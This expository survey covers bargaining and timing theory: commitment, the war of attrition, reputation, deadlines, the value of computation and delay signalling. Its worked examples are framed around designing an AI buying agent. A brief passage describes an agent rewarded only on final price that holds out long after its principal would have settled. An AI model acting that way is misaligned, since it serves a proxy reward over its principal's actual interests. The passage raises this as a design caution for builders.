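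The risk of waiting also depends on what each side can see of the other's commitment. Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, compare two versions of a contest between identical firms. In the first, a firm that invests early fixes the amount at once, and at moderate levels of uncertainty one firm can lead while the other waits. In the second, firms first reveal only when they will invest and choose the amount later, so either both invest early or both wait. Both also continue to invest early at higher levels of uncertainty than in the first version, because if one waited, its rival would invest more. Dewit and Leahy call this defensive commitment. An AI negotiator that saw its counterpart preparing to commit, say by funding an escrow account before naming a price, could face the same pressure to commit early.

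In some markets, commitment becomes more valuable relative to flexibility as uncertainty grows. *Inflexible Repositioning* models one such market, in which two firms choose where to position their products while demand shifts. When uncertainty is large enough, one firm commits never to move and the other stays flexible. This commitment can benefit both firms.

### What changes in bargaining

All these results about rivals come from firms competing for customers. A firm that invests second usually still earns something, and one that invests too early gets a poor return. Two negotiators need each other's agreement, so a mistaken commitment can destroy the whole surplus. An investor also mainly needs to know the state of the market, whereas a negotiator mainly needs to know what the other side would accept, and can learn about that from how the other side behaves.

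Yao (2024), in *Brook no compromise*, builds a model around this kind of evidence. Two political groups must agree on one of two reforms to replace a status quo that both dislike, but each prefers a different reform. A "soft" group would accept the other's reform rather than keep the status quo, and a "hard" group would not. Neither group knows which kind the other is. From time to time, each gets a chance to play hardball by committing irrevocably to its own reform, leaving the other only to accept or refuse.

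A hard group commits at its first chance. Each quiet week is therefore evidence that the other side is soft. A soft group waits until it is confident enough, and from then on commits at its next chance. Leaving aside the possibility of leaks, it stops waiting once the odds that the other side is hard have fallen to

½ × (μ_h + μ_s)/μ_h × D.

Here μ_h and μ_s are the rates at which hard and soft groups get chances to commit. D is the group's gain from getting its own reform instead of the other's, divided by its gain from getting the other's reform instead of the status quo.

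Suppose hard groups get a chance once a week on average, soft groups get one every three weeks, and D is ½. The formula then gives odds of 1 to 3. A group that starts out 80% sure that its opponent is hard has odds of 4 to 1, and it takes about two and a half quiet weeks for those odds to fall to 1 to 3. If the opponent is hard, a soft group that takes its first chance causes an avoidable breakdown 25% of the time, compared with about 2% if it waits.

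In Yao's model, the risk of pre-emption and the gain from waiting come from the same source, so a program can't estimate h and V_inf separately. Being pre-empted also isn't always a loss. A soft group facing a hard one does better if the hard group commits first, because the soft group then gets its second choice instead of the status quo. A negotiator that used a single V_second for every kind of opponent would overlook this and commit too early.

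A soft group waits longer to commit once its willingness to compromise has leaked. Its opponent then wants to commit as soon as possible, whether hard or soft, so the opponent's silence is weaker evidence that it is soft. Yao finds that more frequent leaks about soft groups leave both sides better off on average, because they make fewer premature commitments.

Silence has the opposite meaning in a war of attrition, where each day without a concession makes the other side look more stubborn. An AI negotiator has to know whether its counterpart's silence means that it hasn't committed or that it hasn't conceded.

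In bargaining, the other side can also use a delay. *Option Values and Bargaining Delays* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) considers two parties negotiating over an asset whose value can change. An offer gives the party receiving it an option if that party can wait for news before answering. Suppose a seller could get 250 elsewhere today, and either 230 or 270 tomorrow with equal chances. A buyer's offer of 250 that stays open overnight is worth 260 to the seller on average, since the seller can take it if the market falls and sell elsewhere if it rises. In Avery and Zemsky's model, patient parties respond by making cautious offers, which the other side rejects when the value goes up. A buyer who commits early but leaves the seller time to answer should therefore allow for this option when calculating V_now.

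The seller's fallback can also change while the buyer deliberates. *Outside Option and Optimal Bargaining Dynamics* (2022) works out the best strategy for a party whose counterpart has a changing alternative to the deal. The strategy includes a delay before a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. When the alternative improves and the counterpart threatens to leave, the party permanently lowers its demand and applies less pressure. So what the buyer learned about a rival bid on Monday may be out of date by Wednesday, and V_inf should reflect what the buyer will know when it commits.

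### Estimating the gain before doing the thinking

An agent can calculate the expected value of thinking before it does any. The buyer calculated V_inf without knowing the other bid. It listed the possible answers, found its best demand for each, and averaged the payoffs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to a program's own calculations in the late 1980s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act.

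*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. If every computation costs c, the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For the buyer, perfect information is worth 15, so if each step of thinking costs 0.5, the average should not exceed 30 steps. If each step also carries a 1% chance that the seller commits first, which would lose the buyer at least 40 (the difference between 60 and 20), the cost rises to at least 0.9 a step and the limit falls to about 17 steps.

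The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues describe a case in which the evidence keeps returning to an even balance, and the best policy keeps computing because the expected benefit of the next step always exceeds the loss from taking it. In rare runs, the total loss from computing is greater than the decision was worth. An agent should therefore weigh the next step's expected benefit against the loss from taking it each time, ignoring how much computing it has already done.

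A simple way to do this is to look one step ahead, but Hay and colleagues show that this rule tends to stop too early. Suppose the buyer can run independent checks on the other bid, each right 65% of the time. One check alone is worthless, because even if it points to the lower bid, demanding 90 is worth only 58.5 and the buyer would still demand 60. But if two checks both point to the lower bid, that bid is 78% likely and demanding 90 is worth about 70. Running both checks is worth 2.7 on average, yet a negotiator that judges each check by itself would run neither and commit at once. If it looks one step ahead and finds that another check is worth running, though, it can trust that result, because the best policy would also continue.

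Looking further ahead itself takes a lot of computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best next computation can take more work than running several ordinary ones. An agent that handles many negotiations can instead learn from experience. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that, after deciding, a program can measure both how good its decision was and how long it took, so it can learn to predict each separately. Decision quality is harder to measure in bargaining, because a buyer whose demand of 60 succeeds seldom finds out whether 90 would have succeeded too.

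Simulated negotiations avoid that problem because the designer knows both sides' limits. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes giving a model randomly chosen amounts of computation on the same problem and measuring how its accuracy changes. A builder could measure bargaining payoffs instead of accuracy to see how V_inf grows with thinking time. The paper also warns that a reasoning model may keep searching after the expected benefit has become small, if its training favoured long answers for their own sake.

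*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added a step in which language-model agents explicitly choose their computations. For agents built on three frontier models, this improved results in every matched comparison on four benchmarks at the main budget settings, partly because the agents used more of the available budget. No rival could act while the agents were thinking, so the result is evidence that agents can direct their thinking well, but it doesn't show whether they would stop in time against an opponent.

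### Possibilities the agent has not considered

An agent can average only over possibilities it has thought of. Suppose the buyer considers only bids of 210 and 240, but there is a 20% chance that the seller already has a bid of 250 from a customer the buyer has overlooked. The other two bids have a 40% chance each. The buyer still believes that demanding 60 is safe, but the seller would refuse it one time in five, so the demand is worth 48. If thinking would reveal the true bid, including one of 250, V_inf is 70. The correct limit on h is then 22/50, or 44%, but the buyer still calculates 27%. At a risk of 35%, the buyer would commit, although waiting would be worth 52.5 and committing only 48.

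A buyer can also wait too long because of an oversight. If it hasn't noticed that the seller's board meets this afternoon, it will underestimate h.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, tested a related decision. A learner predicts labels using a simple rule, and some predictions fail. It can wait, record an exception, or accept a penalty to consider a wider set of rules. The best choice depends on the evidence, the size of the penalty, and how many predictions remain. In one case, with the evidence unchanged, raising the penalty changed the best choice from considering the wider set to waiting, and then to recording an exception.

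Small networks trained on this task learned when to widen the search, but language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. When they saw only the history, their predictions shifted after failures but their decisions stayed the same. Three models that reasoned at length could weigh the gain from widening the search against what it required them to give up, once the researchers told them the size of the gain. Given only the history, just one of the three finished its reasoning, and it still failed to estimate the gain. A company would probably negotiate with a much larger language model, which may do better. But the task was also easier than negotiating in one respect, because Li and colleagues had defined the wider set of rules in advance, and no one can give a negotiator a complete list of what it might have missed.

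A builder can roughly correct for gaps in the agent's original list by recording how often further thinking in past negotiations turned up something missing from it, and how much that changed the payoff. If this happened in one negotiation out of five, an agent that assumes its list is complete is probably overstating V_now. The correction will be least reliable in an unfamiliar kind of deal, where the agent is also most likely to have missed something.

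## Deciding how long to hold out

The previous section covered waiting before either side commits, but the two sides can also end up waiting after they have taken incompatible positions. Suppose the buyer has offered 240 for the machine and the seller has asked for 260. Each side would get 60 of the surplus of 100 at its own price. Either can end the dispute at any moment by accepting the other's price and taking 40. Whoever holds out longer gets 60, but both lose while they wait.

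### Why informed negotiators should settle at once

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) had two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each knows how much the other loses by waiting. Suppose the sum is 100 and a deal loses 10% of its value each round. A player who refuses an offer makes the next one, so the proposer has to offer the responder as much as the responder could get by refusing. If proposers keep x, a responder who refuses will keep x a round later, which is worth 0.9x today. So x + 0.9x = 100, which makes x 52.6, and the responder accepts 47.4 in the first round. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Cramton (1992) gives the general shares as 1/(1 + δ) for the proposer and δ/(1 + δ) for the responder, where δ is the fraction of the value that survives a round of delay.

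The more patient player does better. If the first proposer loses 5% a round and the other player loses 10%, the first proposer gets 69% of the total. If the other player proposes first, the patient player still gets 65.5%. If each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, a first proposer who loses even slightly less than the other player takes everything.

Patience therefore determines each player's share, but nobody actually waits, because each player can work out that refusing an offer would never bring more than accepting it. Something else must explain long disputes.

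One possible explanation for delay is that a party can choose whether to make waiting expensive. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, a union decides in each period whether to strike while it negotiates with a firm. Some equilibria include several periods of strikes before a deal, although both sides are rational and fully informed. Economists more often explain delay by the parties' uncertainty. In Cramton's model, neither party knows what the deal is worth to the other, and a party shows its valuation by how long it waits. In the models below, the uncertainty is instead about whether the other side will ever give way.

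### The war of attrition

In the basic war of attrition, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced, two sides compete for a prize V, and each loses c per unit of time until one of them concedes. In the machine dispute, V is 20, the difference between the 60 a side gets by winning and the 40 it gets by conceding. Suppose waiting costs each side 4 a day.

If the buyer thinks the seller will concede at a rate of h per day, waiting another day is worth about h × V and costs c. The buyer should keep waiting if h is above c/V and concede at once if h is below it. It is indifferent only when h equals c/V, and the same reasoning applies to the seller. In the equilibrium where both might win, each side therefore concedes at random at the rate c/V, which is 4/20, or 0.2 a day.

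On average, neither side gains anything from the contest. The buyer expects the same from holding out as from conceding at once, which brings only the 40 already on offer. With each side conceding at a rate of 0.2 a day, the dispute lasts 2.5 days on average. Waiting costs the two sides a combined 8 a day, so the average total is 20, which is the whole prize.

A serious gap in this model is that it has many other equilibria, including one in which the buyer always concedes immediately because it expects the seller never to, and one in which the roles are reversed. The model also oddly implies that lowering the buyer's waiting cost makes the buyer more likely to concede first. If that cost falls to 2 a day, the seller needs to concede at a rate of only 0.1 a day to keep the buyer waiting, while the buyer still concedes at 0.2, so the buyer concedes first two times out of three.

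### When the other side may never give way

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, close this gap by assuming a small chance that each side is an obstinate type, which always demands the same share, accepts anything at least as good, and refuses everything else, however much it loses by waiting. A person might behave this way because of a rule of thumb, and a program might do so because it has a fixed limit it has no authority to change.

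A flexible side can pretend to be obstinate. If it instead makes a slightly better offer to end the dispute, it reveals that it is flexible while the other side might still be obstinate. The other side then does best to keep demanding its full share, and the flexible side gains nothing by delaying further. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers often, a small concession leads almost immediately to a complete one, so each side is effectively choosing between standing firm and giving in.

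The order and timing of offers then hardly matter once both sides have stated their opening demands, whereas in Rubinstein's model they matter a great deal. There, if two equally patient sides alternate offers, and a program takes one second to counter while a person takes a minute, the program gets about 98% of the surplus. A builder can't count on that advantage against a counterpart that may be obstinate.

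Let a₁ and a₂ be the two demands as fractions of the surplus, and r₁ and r₂ the rates at which a deal loses value for each side. Side i concedes at the rate

λᵢ = rⱼ × (1 − aᵢ) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1),

where j is the other side. This is c/V again. Side j would get 1 − aᵢ by conceding, so each day of waiting costs it rⱼ × (1 − aᵢ), and by winning it would gain an extra a₁ + a₂ − 1.

Only flexible sides concede, so a side that holds out looks more and more likely to be obstinate. If side i has an initial probability zᵢ of being obstinate and does not concede at the outset, the other side becomes certain that it is obstinate after −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ days, because a flexible side would have conceded by then.

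In equilibrium both reputations must be complete on the same day. Suppose the buyer's were complete first. A flexible seller, now sure that the buyer would never yield, would concede at that moment. But a flexible buyer would see this coming and stop conceding just beforehand, so its silence would no longer prove anything. To prevent this, the side that is slower to establish its reputation has to concede at the very start with some probability. If it does not, its refusal makes it look obstinate enough to catch up. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, writes the probability that the slower side i concedes at once as

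1 − zᵢ × zⱼ^(−λᵢ/λⱼ).

#### A worked case

In the machine example, both sides demand 0.6. If a deal loses value at 10% a day for each side, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2, or 0.2 a day. Suppose the buyer has a 0.10 chance of being obstinate and the seller has a 0.05 chance.

The buyer would take 11.5 days to fully establish its reputation, and the seller would take 15. Because the seller is slower, it gives in immediately with probability 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. A flexible buyer gets 60 if the seller gives in immediately and can do no better than 40 otherwise, so it expects 50. A flexible seller expects 40.

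If the seller does not give in at the start, the buyer raises its estimate of the probability that the seller is obstinate from 5% to 10%, and the two are evenly matched from then on.

| Days since the start | Chance that neither has conceded | Chance that each is obstinate, if neither has conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 18% |
| 6 | 9% | 33% |
| 9 | 3% | 60% |
| 11.5 | 1% | 100% |

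The buyer's whole advantage comes from the chance that the seller gives in at the start. After that, the expected gain from waiting another day exactly equals the loss from delay. A flexible buyer should concede by day 11.5, because a seller that hasn't conceded by then never will. Both sides are obstinate only 0.5% of the time, so nearly all of the loss comes from late deals rather than failed ones.

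### Choosing a date to give up

In this equilibrium, conceding on any day up to 11.5 is equally good, so the model gives a latest date but no best one. A real counterpart may concede faster than the theory requires. The buyer should then wait another day only as long as

(1 − p) × μ × V > c,

where p is the current chance that the seller is obstinate and μ is the rate at which flexible sellers concede.

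Suppose a builder's records show that flexible sellers concede at a rate of 0.4 a day and that one seller in ten never concedes. With V at 20 and c at 4, the buyer should hold out until p reaches one half, which takes about five and a half days. This plan is worth 45 on average, compared with 40 for conceding at once and 43 for never conceding. If four sellers in ten were obstinate, the buyer should give up after a day, and if half were, it should concede at once.

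The seller must not be able to predict when the buyer will give up. A seller who knew that the buyer would give up after five and a half days would wait six. A company that runs the same program in thousands of negotiations should therefore vary the date between them, since the other sides may share what they have seen.

People behave roughly as Abreu and Gul's theory predicts, but they hold out too long. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory and introduced obstinate types into the game. Subjects imitated the obstinate demands, as predicted, and some others opened with demands modest enough to fit what the obstinate types wanted. But subjects made aggressive demands too often, and their conflicts lasted longer than predicted. A program that took its concession rates from the equations would therefore tend to predict that people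 will yield sooner than they do, which is a good reason to estimate μ from records. Embrey and colleagues think the model is most useful where the source of the obstinacy is well established. A published rule that an agent cannot exceed its limit would be one such source.

### Cheap waiting as bargaining power

Now suppose that each side has a 10% chance of being obstinate and that each still loses 10% a day to delay. They are evenly matched, neither gives in at the start, and each expects 40.

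If the buyer's cost of delay falls by half, to 5% a day, the seller has to concede at a rate of only 0.1 a day to keep the buyer waiting. The seller's silence is then weaker evidence of obstinacy, so it would take 23 days instead of 11.5 to fully establish its reputation for being obstinate. To make up the difference, the seller concedes at once 68.4% of the time. The buyer's expected share rises from 40 to 53.7 because disputes end sooner, and the seller still expects 40.

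The buyer would have to start with a 32% chance of being obstinate, instead of 10%, to get the same advantage from reputation alone. The odd implication of the basic war of attrition also disappears, because the side that loses less by waiting is now the stronger one.

This advantage grows as obstinacy becomes rarer. If each side had a 1% chance of being obstinate instead of 10%, the seller would give in at once 90% of the time. If each side can choose among many possible demands, then as that chance approaches zero, delay disappears and side i's share approaches rⱼ/(rᵢ + rⱼ), which is two thirds for this buyer. Rubinstein's model gives the same share when the two sides make rapid offers at equal intervals.

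That agreement is some reason to trust the result, although in both theories the whole division depends on something small. Abreu and Gul object that the outcome in Rubinstein's model depends entirely on slight impatience between offers, and they concede that a critic could say the same about slight irrationality in theirs.

An agent with useful thinking to do during the wait therefore has more bargaining power, though Abreu and Gul do not model this. Suppose the buyer loses 4 a day through delay but spends the time finding errors in the draft contract, which is worth 2 a day. Its net loss is 2 a day, the same as if it lost 5% a day, so it should expect about 53.7 instead of 40.

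This works only if the buyer couldn't do the thinking just as well after signing. The seller also has to know that the buyer is using the time well, because otherwise the seller has no reason to give in sooner. The advantage lasts only while the buyer still has something to find. If it checks the whole contract on the first day, waiting through the second hurts it as much as it would hurt a buyer with nothing to check.

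Builders can also make an agent too willing to wait. The agent loses nothing by waiting, but its principal may have a production line standing idle. If the builder rewards the agent only for the final price, it will negotiate as if its r were zero, and it may hold out long after its principal would have preferred to settle.

### Deadlines

So far either side could have waited indefinitely. With a firm deadline, patience may stop mattering. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses automated agents that each have a private deadline and can make or accept offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything. If the buyer has to close by Wednesday and the seller by Friday, the buyer pays 300 on Wednesday.

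Neither agent can escape this by offering a compromise earlier. An offer suggests that the agent making it is close to its deadline, so the other agent should refuse and wait. If the other agent accepts, the one that made the offer learns that it offered too much and could have outlasted its opponent. In most cases, neither side's impatience or attitude to risk changes the result.

In such a setting, a principal could help its agent more by extending the deadline than by telling it to be patient. An accidental deadline would be just as harmful as a real one. If an agent's session closes after an hour and the agent cannot resume the talks, its deadline is one hour, even if its principal could have waited a week.

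A side may also be able to create a deadline by threatening to walk away. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* adds this option to bargaining with obstinate types. The threat is credible because the side making it might be a type that has to carry it out. When only one side can make the threat, it gains bargaining power and the wasteful delay disappears.

#### What people do as time runs out

People in real negotiations often settle close to the deadline. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) cite a sample of civil court cases in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. They also cite experiments by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) in which agreements clustered near the deadline. This pattern was far more consistent across bargaining conditions than other features of the outcome were.

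Gneezy and colleagues then tested whether a deadline also changes how the money is divided. A proposer offered a responder some of 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. If the responder refused, the proposer could make a higher offer or end the game with nothing for either player. Without a deadline, a responder who cares only about money should keep refusing until the offer reaches 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the last second and offer one token. In two further versions, the proposer could abandon the first responder and turn to a second.

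| Version | Responder's tokens in theory | Average accepted offer, last five of 25 games |
|---|---|---|
| One responder, no deadline | 24 | 12.9 |
| One responder, three minutes | 1 | 11.4 |
| One responder, one minute | 1 | 10.7 |
| Two responders, no deadline | 23 | 10.1 |
| Two responders, three minutes | 1 | 7.1 |

With one responder, the deadline shifted about two tokens to the proposer, while theory predicted a shift of 23. The effect was larger when the proposer could turn to someone else. Games with a deadline also ended without a deal more often. Among one-responder games, about 13% ended without a deal when there was no deadline, compared with 20% under the three-minute limit and 22% under the one-minute limit.

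These players could both see their shared deadline, so the experiment does not directly test Sandholm and Vulkan's prediction about private deadlines. It does suggest that an AI negotiator should not expect a person to concede everything in the final second. If a program waits until then and offers the person almost nothing, the person may refuse when there is no time left to improve the offer. Two programs built only to maximise their own payoffs might behave more as the theory predicts.

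### When holding out destroys more than it wins

Against an equally matched opponent, a win can come too late to be worth the wait. At a loss of 10% a day, winning 60 after two and a half days is worth about 47 today, more than the 40 the buyer could have had at the start. A win after four days is worth only about 40, and one after five days about 36. Late wins and late concessions cancel out the gains from early wins, so holding out is worth only 40 on average.

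When two equally matched sides demand the same share, each can expect only what the other's demand leaves it, so larger demands leave both worse off. The table assumes that obstinacy is rare and that each day of delay reduces a deal's value by 10%.

| Demand on each side | Expected by each side | Lost through delay | Average length of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 days |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 7 days |
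| 80 | 20 | 60 | 15 days |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 40 days |

Higher demands prolong the dispute because they increase the gain from winning and reduce the loss from waiting. If both sides demand 90, a side that concedes gets only 10, so it loses just 1 by waiting a day but would gain 80 by winning.

A negotiator can avoid some of this loss by asking for less, even if the other side does not. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of being obstinate and the seller demands 60. A buyer that also demands 60 expects 40. If it demands 50 instead, the seller has less reason to fight and gives in at once 37% of the time. The buyer then expects 43.7 and the seller 50, so both are better off. This assumes that the buyer is as likely to be obstinate when it demands 50 as when it demands 60. The buyer has to open with 50 to get this gain, because dropping from 60 to 50 later would show that it was flexible.

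The deal may also disappear while the two sides wait. If the seller has a 5% chance each day of finding another customer, the buyer risks losing the 40 it could have accepted, which adds 2 a day to its waiting cost. In the example with an estimated concession rate of 0.4, this cuts the best time to hold out from five and a half days to less than three.

Delay can be harder to avoid when one side's limit is private. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, study a buyer who does not know which of two production costs the seller has. Suppose the lowest price the seller of the machine would accept is either 200 or 280. If the buyer offers 240, a seller with the higher limit would lose by accepting, so it can refuse indefinitely and demand the whole surplus. A seller with the lower limit would like to imitate it. Delay discourages this because the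 low-limit seller would lose more by waiting than it would gain from a higher price.

The delays in Abreu and Gul's model vanish as obstinate types become very rare, but the delay in Pei and Vairo's model remains. They find that it arises only when the seller's two possible costs are far enough apart and the lower one is likely enough. Otherwise the buyer does better to offer a price that both kinds of seller would accept immediately. When separating them is better for the buyer, it uses the dispute to find out the seller's limit, and it loses the whole surplus if that limit is the high one.

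## What to think about, and what a pause tells the other side

A negotiator that has decided to wait still has to choose what to think about. In the machine example, the buyer's agent could look for other suppliers, try to find out what the seller would accept, or work out how to get more use from the machine. How much each helps depends largely on who will make the final offer. The seller also sees how long the agent takes to reply and may draw conclusions from the delay.

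### Computing a better fallback

Larson and Sandholm's *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000) treats the choice of what to compute as part of the bargaining game. In its example, two delivery companies can each plan routes for their own vehicles, or they can pool their vehicles and deliveries under a joint plan, which may save mileage because one company already drives near the other's customers. Finding the best routes would take too long, so each company's program improves its plans step by step and uses the best one it has when time runs out.

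At each step, a program can work on its own company's plan, the other company's plan or the joint plan. Neither program sees what the other is computing. At the deadline one of them, the proposer, offers the other a payment for pooling. If the receiver accepts, the companies carry out the proposer's joint plan and the proposer keeps the rest of the plan's value. If the receiver refuses, each company falls back on its own plan.

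To divide its time well, a program has to predict how much more computing would improve its solutions. It does this with a performance profile, a record of how good an algorithm's solutions tend to be after each amount of computing. Larson and Sandholm arrange the record as a tree. Each level stands for one more step of computing, each branch leads to a solution quality that earlier runs reached, and the share of runs that took a branch gives its probability. The tree can hold different forecasts for two runs that both have a plan worth 8, if one got there in a sudden jump and the other improved slowly.

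The receiver should work only on its own plan, whatever the profiles look like. If the companies pool, they will use the proposer's joint plan, so any joint plan the receiver finds is wasted. A proposer that wants a deal will pay only the value of the receiver's fallback, so the receiver can raise the payment it gets only by improving that fallback.

The proposer's choice is also simple if both programs can predict exactly what each amount of computing will produce. Suppose that by the deadline the proposer could have either a joint plan worth 20 or a plan of its own worth 10, and that the receiver's own plan will be worth 8. The proposer can pool, pay the receiver 8 and keep 12, or go alone and get 10, so it does better to spend all its time on the joint plan.

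Splitting its time between the two plans would leave the proposer worse off than spending it all on either one. If half the time produces a joint plan worth 15 and the other half a plan of its own worth 7, the proposer gets 7 whether it pools or not. Its own plan doesn't help if they pool, because the payment depends only on the receiver's fallback, and the joint plan doesn't help if they don't. Larson and Sandholm prove that a proposer with predictable results never gains by splitting its effort.

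If the receiver's fallback rises to 11, pooling would leave the proposer only 9, so it works on its own plan instead.

| Receiver's fallback | Proposer works on | Receiver gets | Proposer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Joint plan | 6 | 14 |
| 8 | Joint plan | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | Joint plan | 9 | 11 |
| 11 | Its own plan | 11 | 10 |

No value is lost when there is no deal in the last row, because the two separate plans are worth 21 together and the joint plan is worth only 20. In the first three rows, the receiver's computing adds nothing to the total. It improves a plan that nobody will carry out, and the receiver gains only because the proposer has to pay more. A builder who judged the receiver's agent by the quality of the final routes would consider this computing useless, even though it raised the principal's share.

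This advice applies to a party that will face a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. In other kinds of bargaining, as Muthoo explained, a better fallback does not always help. But if the seller of the machine will name the final price, it could ask for almost 300. Finding another supplier at 260 would lower that to 260.

When neither program is told which of them will make the final offer, each can benefit from improving both its fallback and the joint plan. Larson and Sandholm describe an equilibrium here in which each program chooses at random between working only on the joint plan and dividing its time between the plan and its fallback.

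### Working on the other side's problem

A proposer that can't predict the receiver's fallback may gain by computing it. Suppose the fallback is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, the joint plan is worth 20, and the proposer's own plan is worth 2 however long the proposer works on it. If the proposer offers 4, the receiver accepts half the time, and the proposer averages 9. If it offers 12, the receiver always accepts, and the proposer keeps 8. So the proposer offers 4, and half the time there is no deal.

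Now suppose the proposer can discover the receiver's fallback by spending one step on the receiver's routes, but then has a joint plan worth only 18. It offers exactly what the receiver needs and keeps 14 or 6, depending on the fallback, for an average of 10. The better offer more than makes up for the worse joint plan, and the two always reach a deal.

When results are uncertain, the proposer may also switch between problems several times, depending on how each is going. Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm that finds the best policy by working backwards from the deadline. Their bound on its running time grows exponentially with the square of the number of computing steps, so the exact algorithm is practical only for short problems. For longer ones, an agent would need rougher estimates of the next step's value.

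### Why both sides might stay silent until the deadline

The 2000 model allows only one offer. *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) lets the programs take turns making offers while they compute, but this hardly changes the result. In equilibrium, both programs compute and make no offers until the first deadline. The program whose turn it is then makes a single offer, which the other accepts or refuses.

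One reason to wait is that an early offer gives away information. A program would not knowingly make an offer that left it worse off than its fallback, so offering 9 out of a joint plan worth 20 implies that its own plan is worth no more than 11. The other side can use this to bargain harder. If the other side accepts, the offer was probably higher than it needed to be. An early deal would also end the computing. In the earlier example, if the companies pooled halfway through, they would carry out a joint plan worth 15 instead of 20.

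When the two programs have different deadlines, which one is stronger depends partly on whose turn it is to make an offer at the first deadline. In Sandholm and Vulkan's model of private deadlines, by contrast, the program with the later deadline is always stronger. A later deadline still helps here, because a program that fails to reach a deal on Monday and doesn't have to act until Tuesday has another day to improve its own plan.

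The result needs several assumptions:

- **Time matters only because of the deadlines.** Computing is free until then, and a deal doesn't lose value from one day to the next.
- **Neither program sees the other's computing.** But both know the performance profiles, so each can estimate what the other may have found.
- **More computing keeps improving the plans.** If all the plans stop improving before the deadline, the programs may agree early.
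- **Neither program can bind itself while the other computes.** An offer that the other side refuses leaves both as free as before.

The last assumption matters most for an agent that could be pre-empted. If the seller of the machine can commit on Wednesday, a buyer that computes in silence until Friday may have nothing left to propose, so it should use the waiting rule instead. The result is still a useful warning to an agent that makes offers just to see how the other side reacts, because the other side learns from them too.

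### How waiting can show strength

An agent that makes no early offers still reveals something by how long it waits. Cramton's model relies on the fact that a party with little to gain from a deal also loses little by delaying it. Suppose a day's wait reduces the gain from any deal by 10%, and a buyer can pay 240 for the machine today or 236 tomorrow. A buyer who values it at 300 gains 60 today but only 57.6 by waiting. A buyer who values it at 250 gains 10 today and 12.6 by waiting. Only the second buyer would wait, so a seller who sees a buyer waiting can infer that the buyer doesn't value the machine highly.

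In Cramton's equilibrium, both parties start by saying nothing. The one that expects to gain more makes the first offer, which reveals what the deal is worth to it. The other either accepts at once or waits before making a counter-offer, which the first accepts immediately.

In one of his examples, an item is worth 10 to the seller and 40 to the buyer, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. His formulas imply that the seller asks for 40 if offers can follow one another quickly. The table shows how buyers with different values would respond if a deal loses value at 10% a day.

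| Value to the buyer | Wait before replying | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | None | 40 |
| 55 | 3 days | 32.5 |
| 40 | 7 days | 25 |
| 25 | 14 days | 17.5 |

A buyer who values the item at 40 can't get a price of 25 by asking on the first day, because the seller would take it for a buyer who values the item at 70. It has to wait until the deal has lost half its value. The seller can believe this signal because a buyer who values the item at 55 would do worse by copying it. Waiting that long to pay 25 would be worth 15 to that buyer today, compared with 16.9 from a three-day wait.

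Delay works as a signal only if waiting hurts the party that delays, and hurts parties more when they have more to gain. If every buyer lost the same amount per hour of delay, a long wait would not distinguish one buyer from another. Cramton also points out that his equilibrium is one of a continuum, so it shows only one of the ways rational parties could use delay.

### Slow replies on eBay

*The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) tested whether delay has such effects in real sales, using records of eBay negotiations between May 2012 and June 2013. A buyer could offer less than the listed price, and the two sides could then take turns, making up to three offers each. Offers lapsed after 48 hours. The data contained 7.5 million first counter-offers by sellers and 1.9 million by buyers. Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make theirs, though half replied within about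 an hour and a half.

Comparing fast and slow sellers directly could mislead, because a seller may take longer over an unusual item that buyers would treat differently anyway. Fong and Waisman therefore predicted each person's current delay from their delay in an earlier negotiation, with someone else and over a different item (economists call a variable used this way an instrument). A seller who was seldom online last week is likely to be slow this week too, for reasons unrelated to today's buyer. If that assumption is right, differences in predicted delay show the effect of delay itself.

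The table gives their estimates of what happens when the average delay doubles. The percentages are relative changes, so a 4% fall in sales means the share of negotiations that end in a sale falls from 30% to 28.7%.

| Outcome | Seller takes twice as long | Buyer takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Other side makes a counter-offer | 6% less often | 4% less often |
| Other side accepts | 2% less often | 5% more often |
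| Other side declines | 3% more often | 3% more often |
| Item sells in this negotiation | 4% less often | No clear change |
| Final price, if it sells | 0.5% higher | No clear change |

These figures match the coefficients on the natural logarithm of delay, which describe the effect of a 2.7-fold increase in delay. The effects of a doubling would be about 30% smaller.

A slow seller therefore gets a slightly better price, about $0.74 on an average offer, but loses some buyers. If it has no other buyer, doubling its delay leaves it better off only when it would gain less than about $16 by selling the item rather than keeping it. Even this may overstate the benefit of delay, since the average price of completed sales can rise simply because buyers who would have paid less have dropped out.

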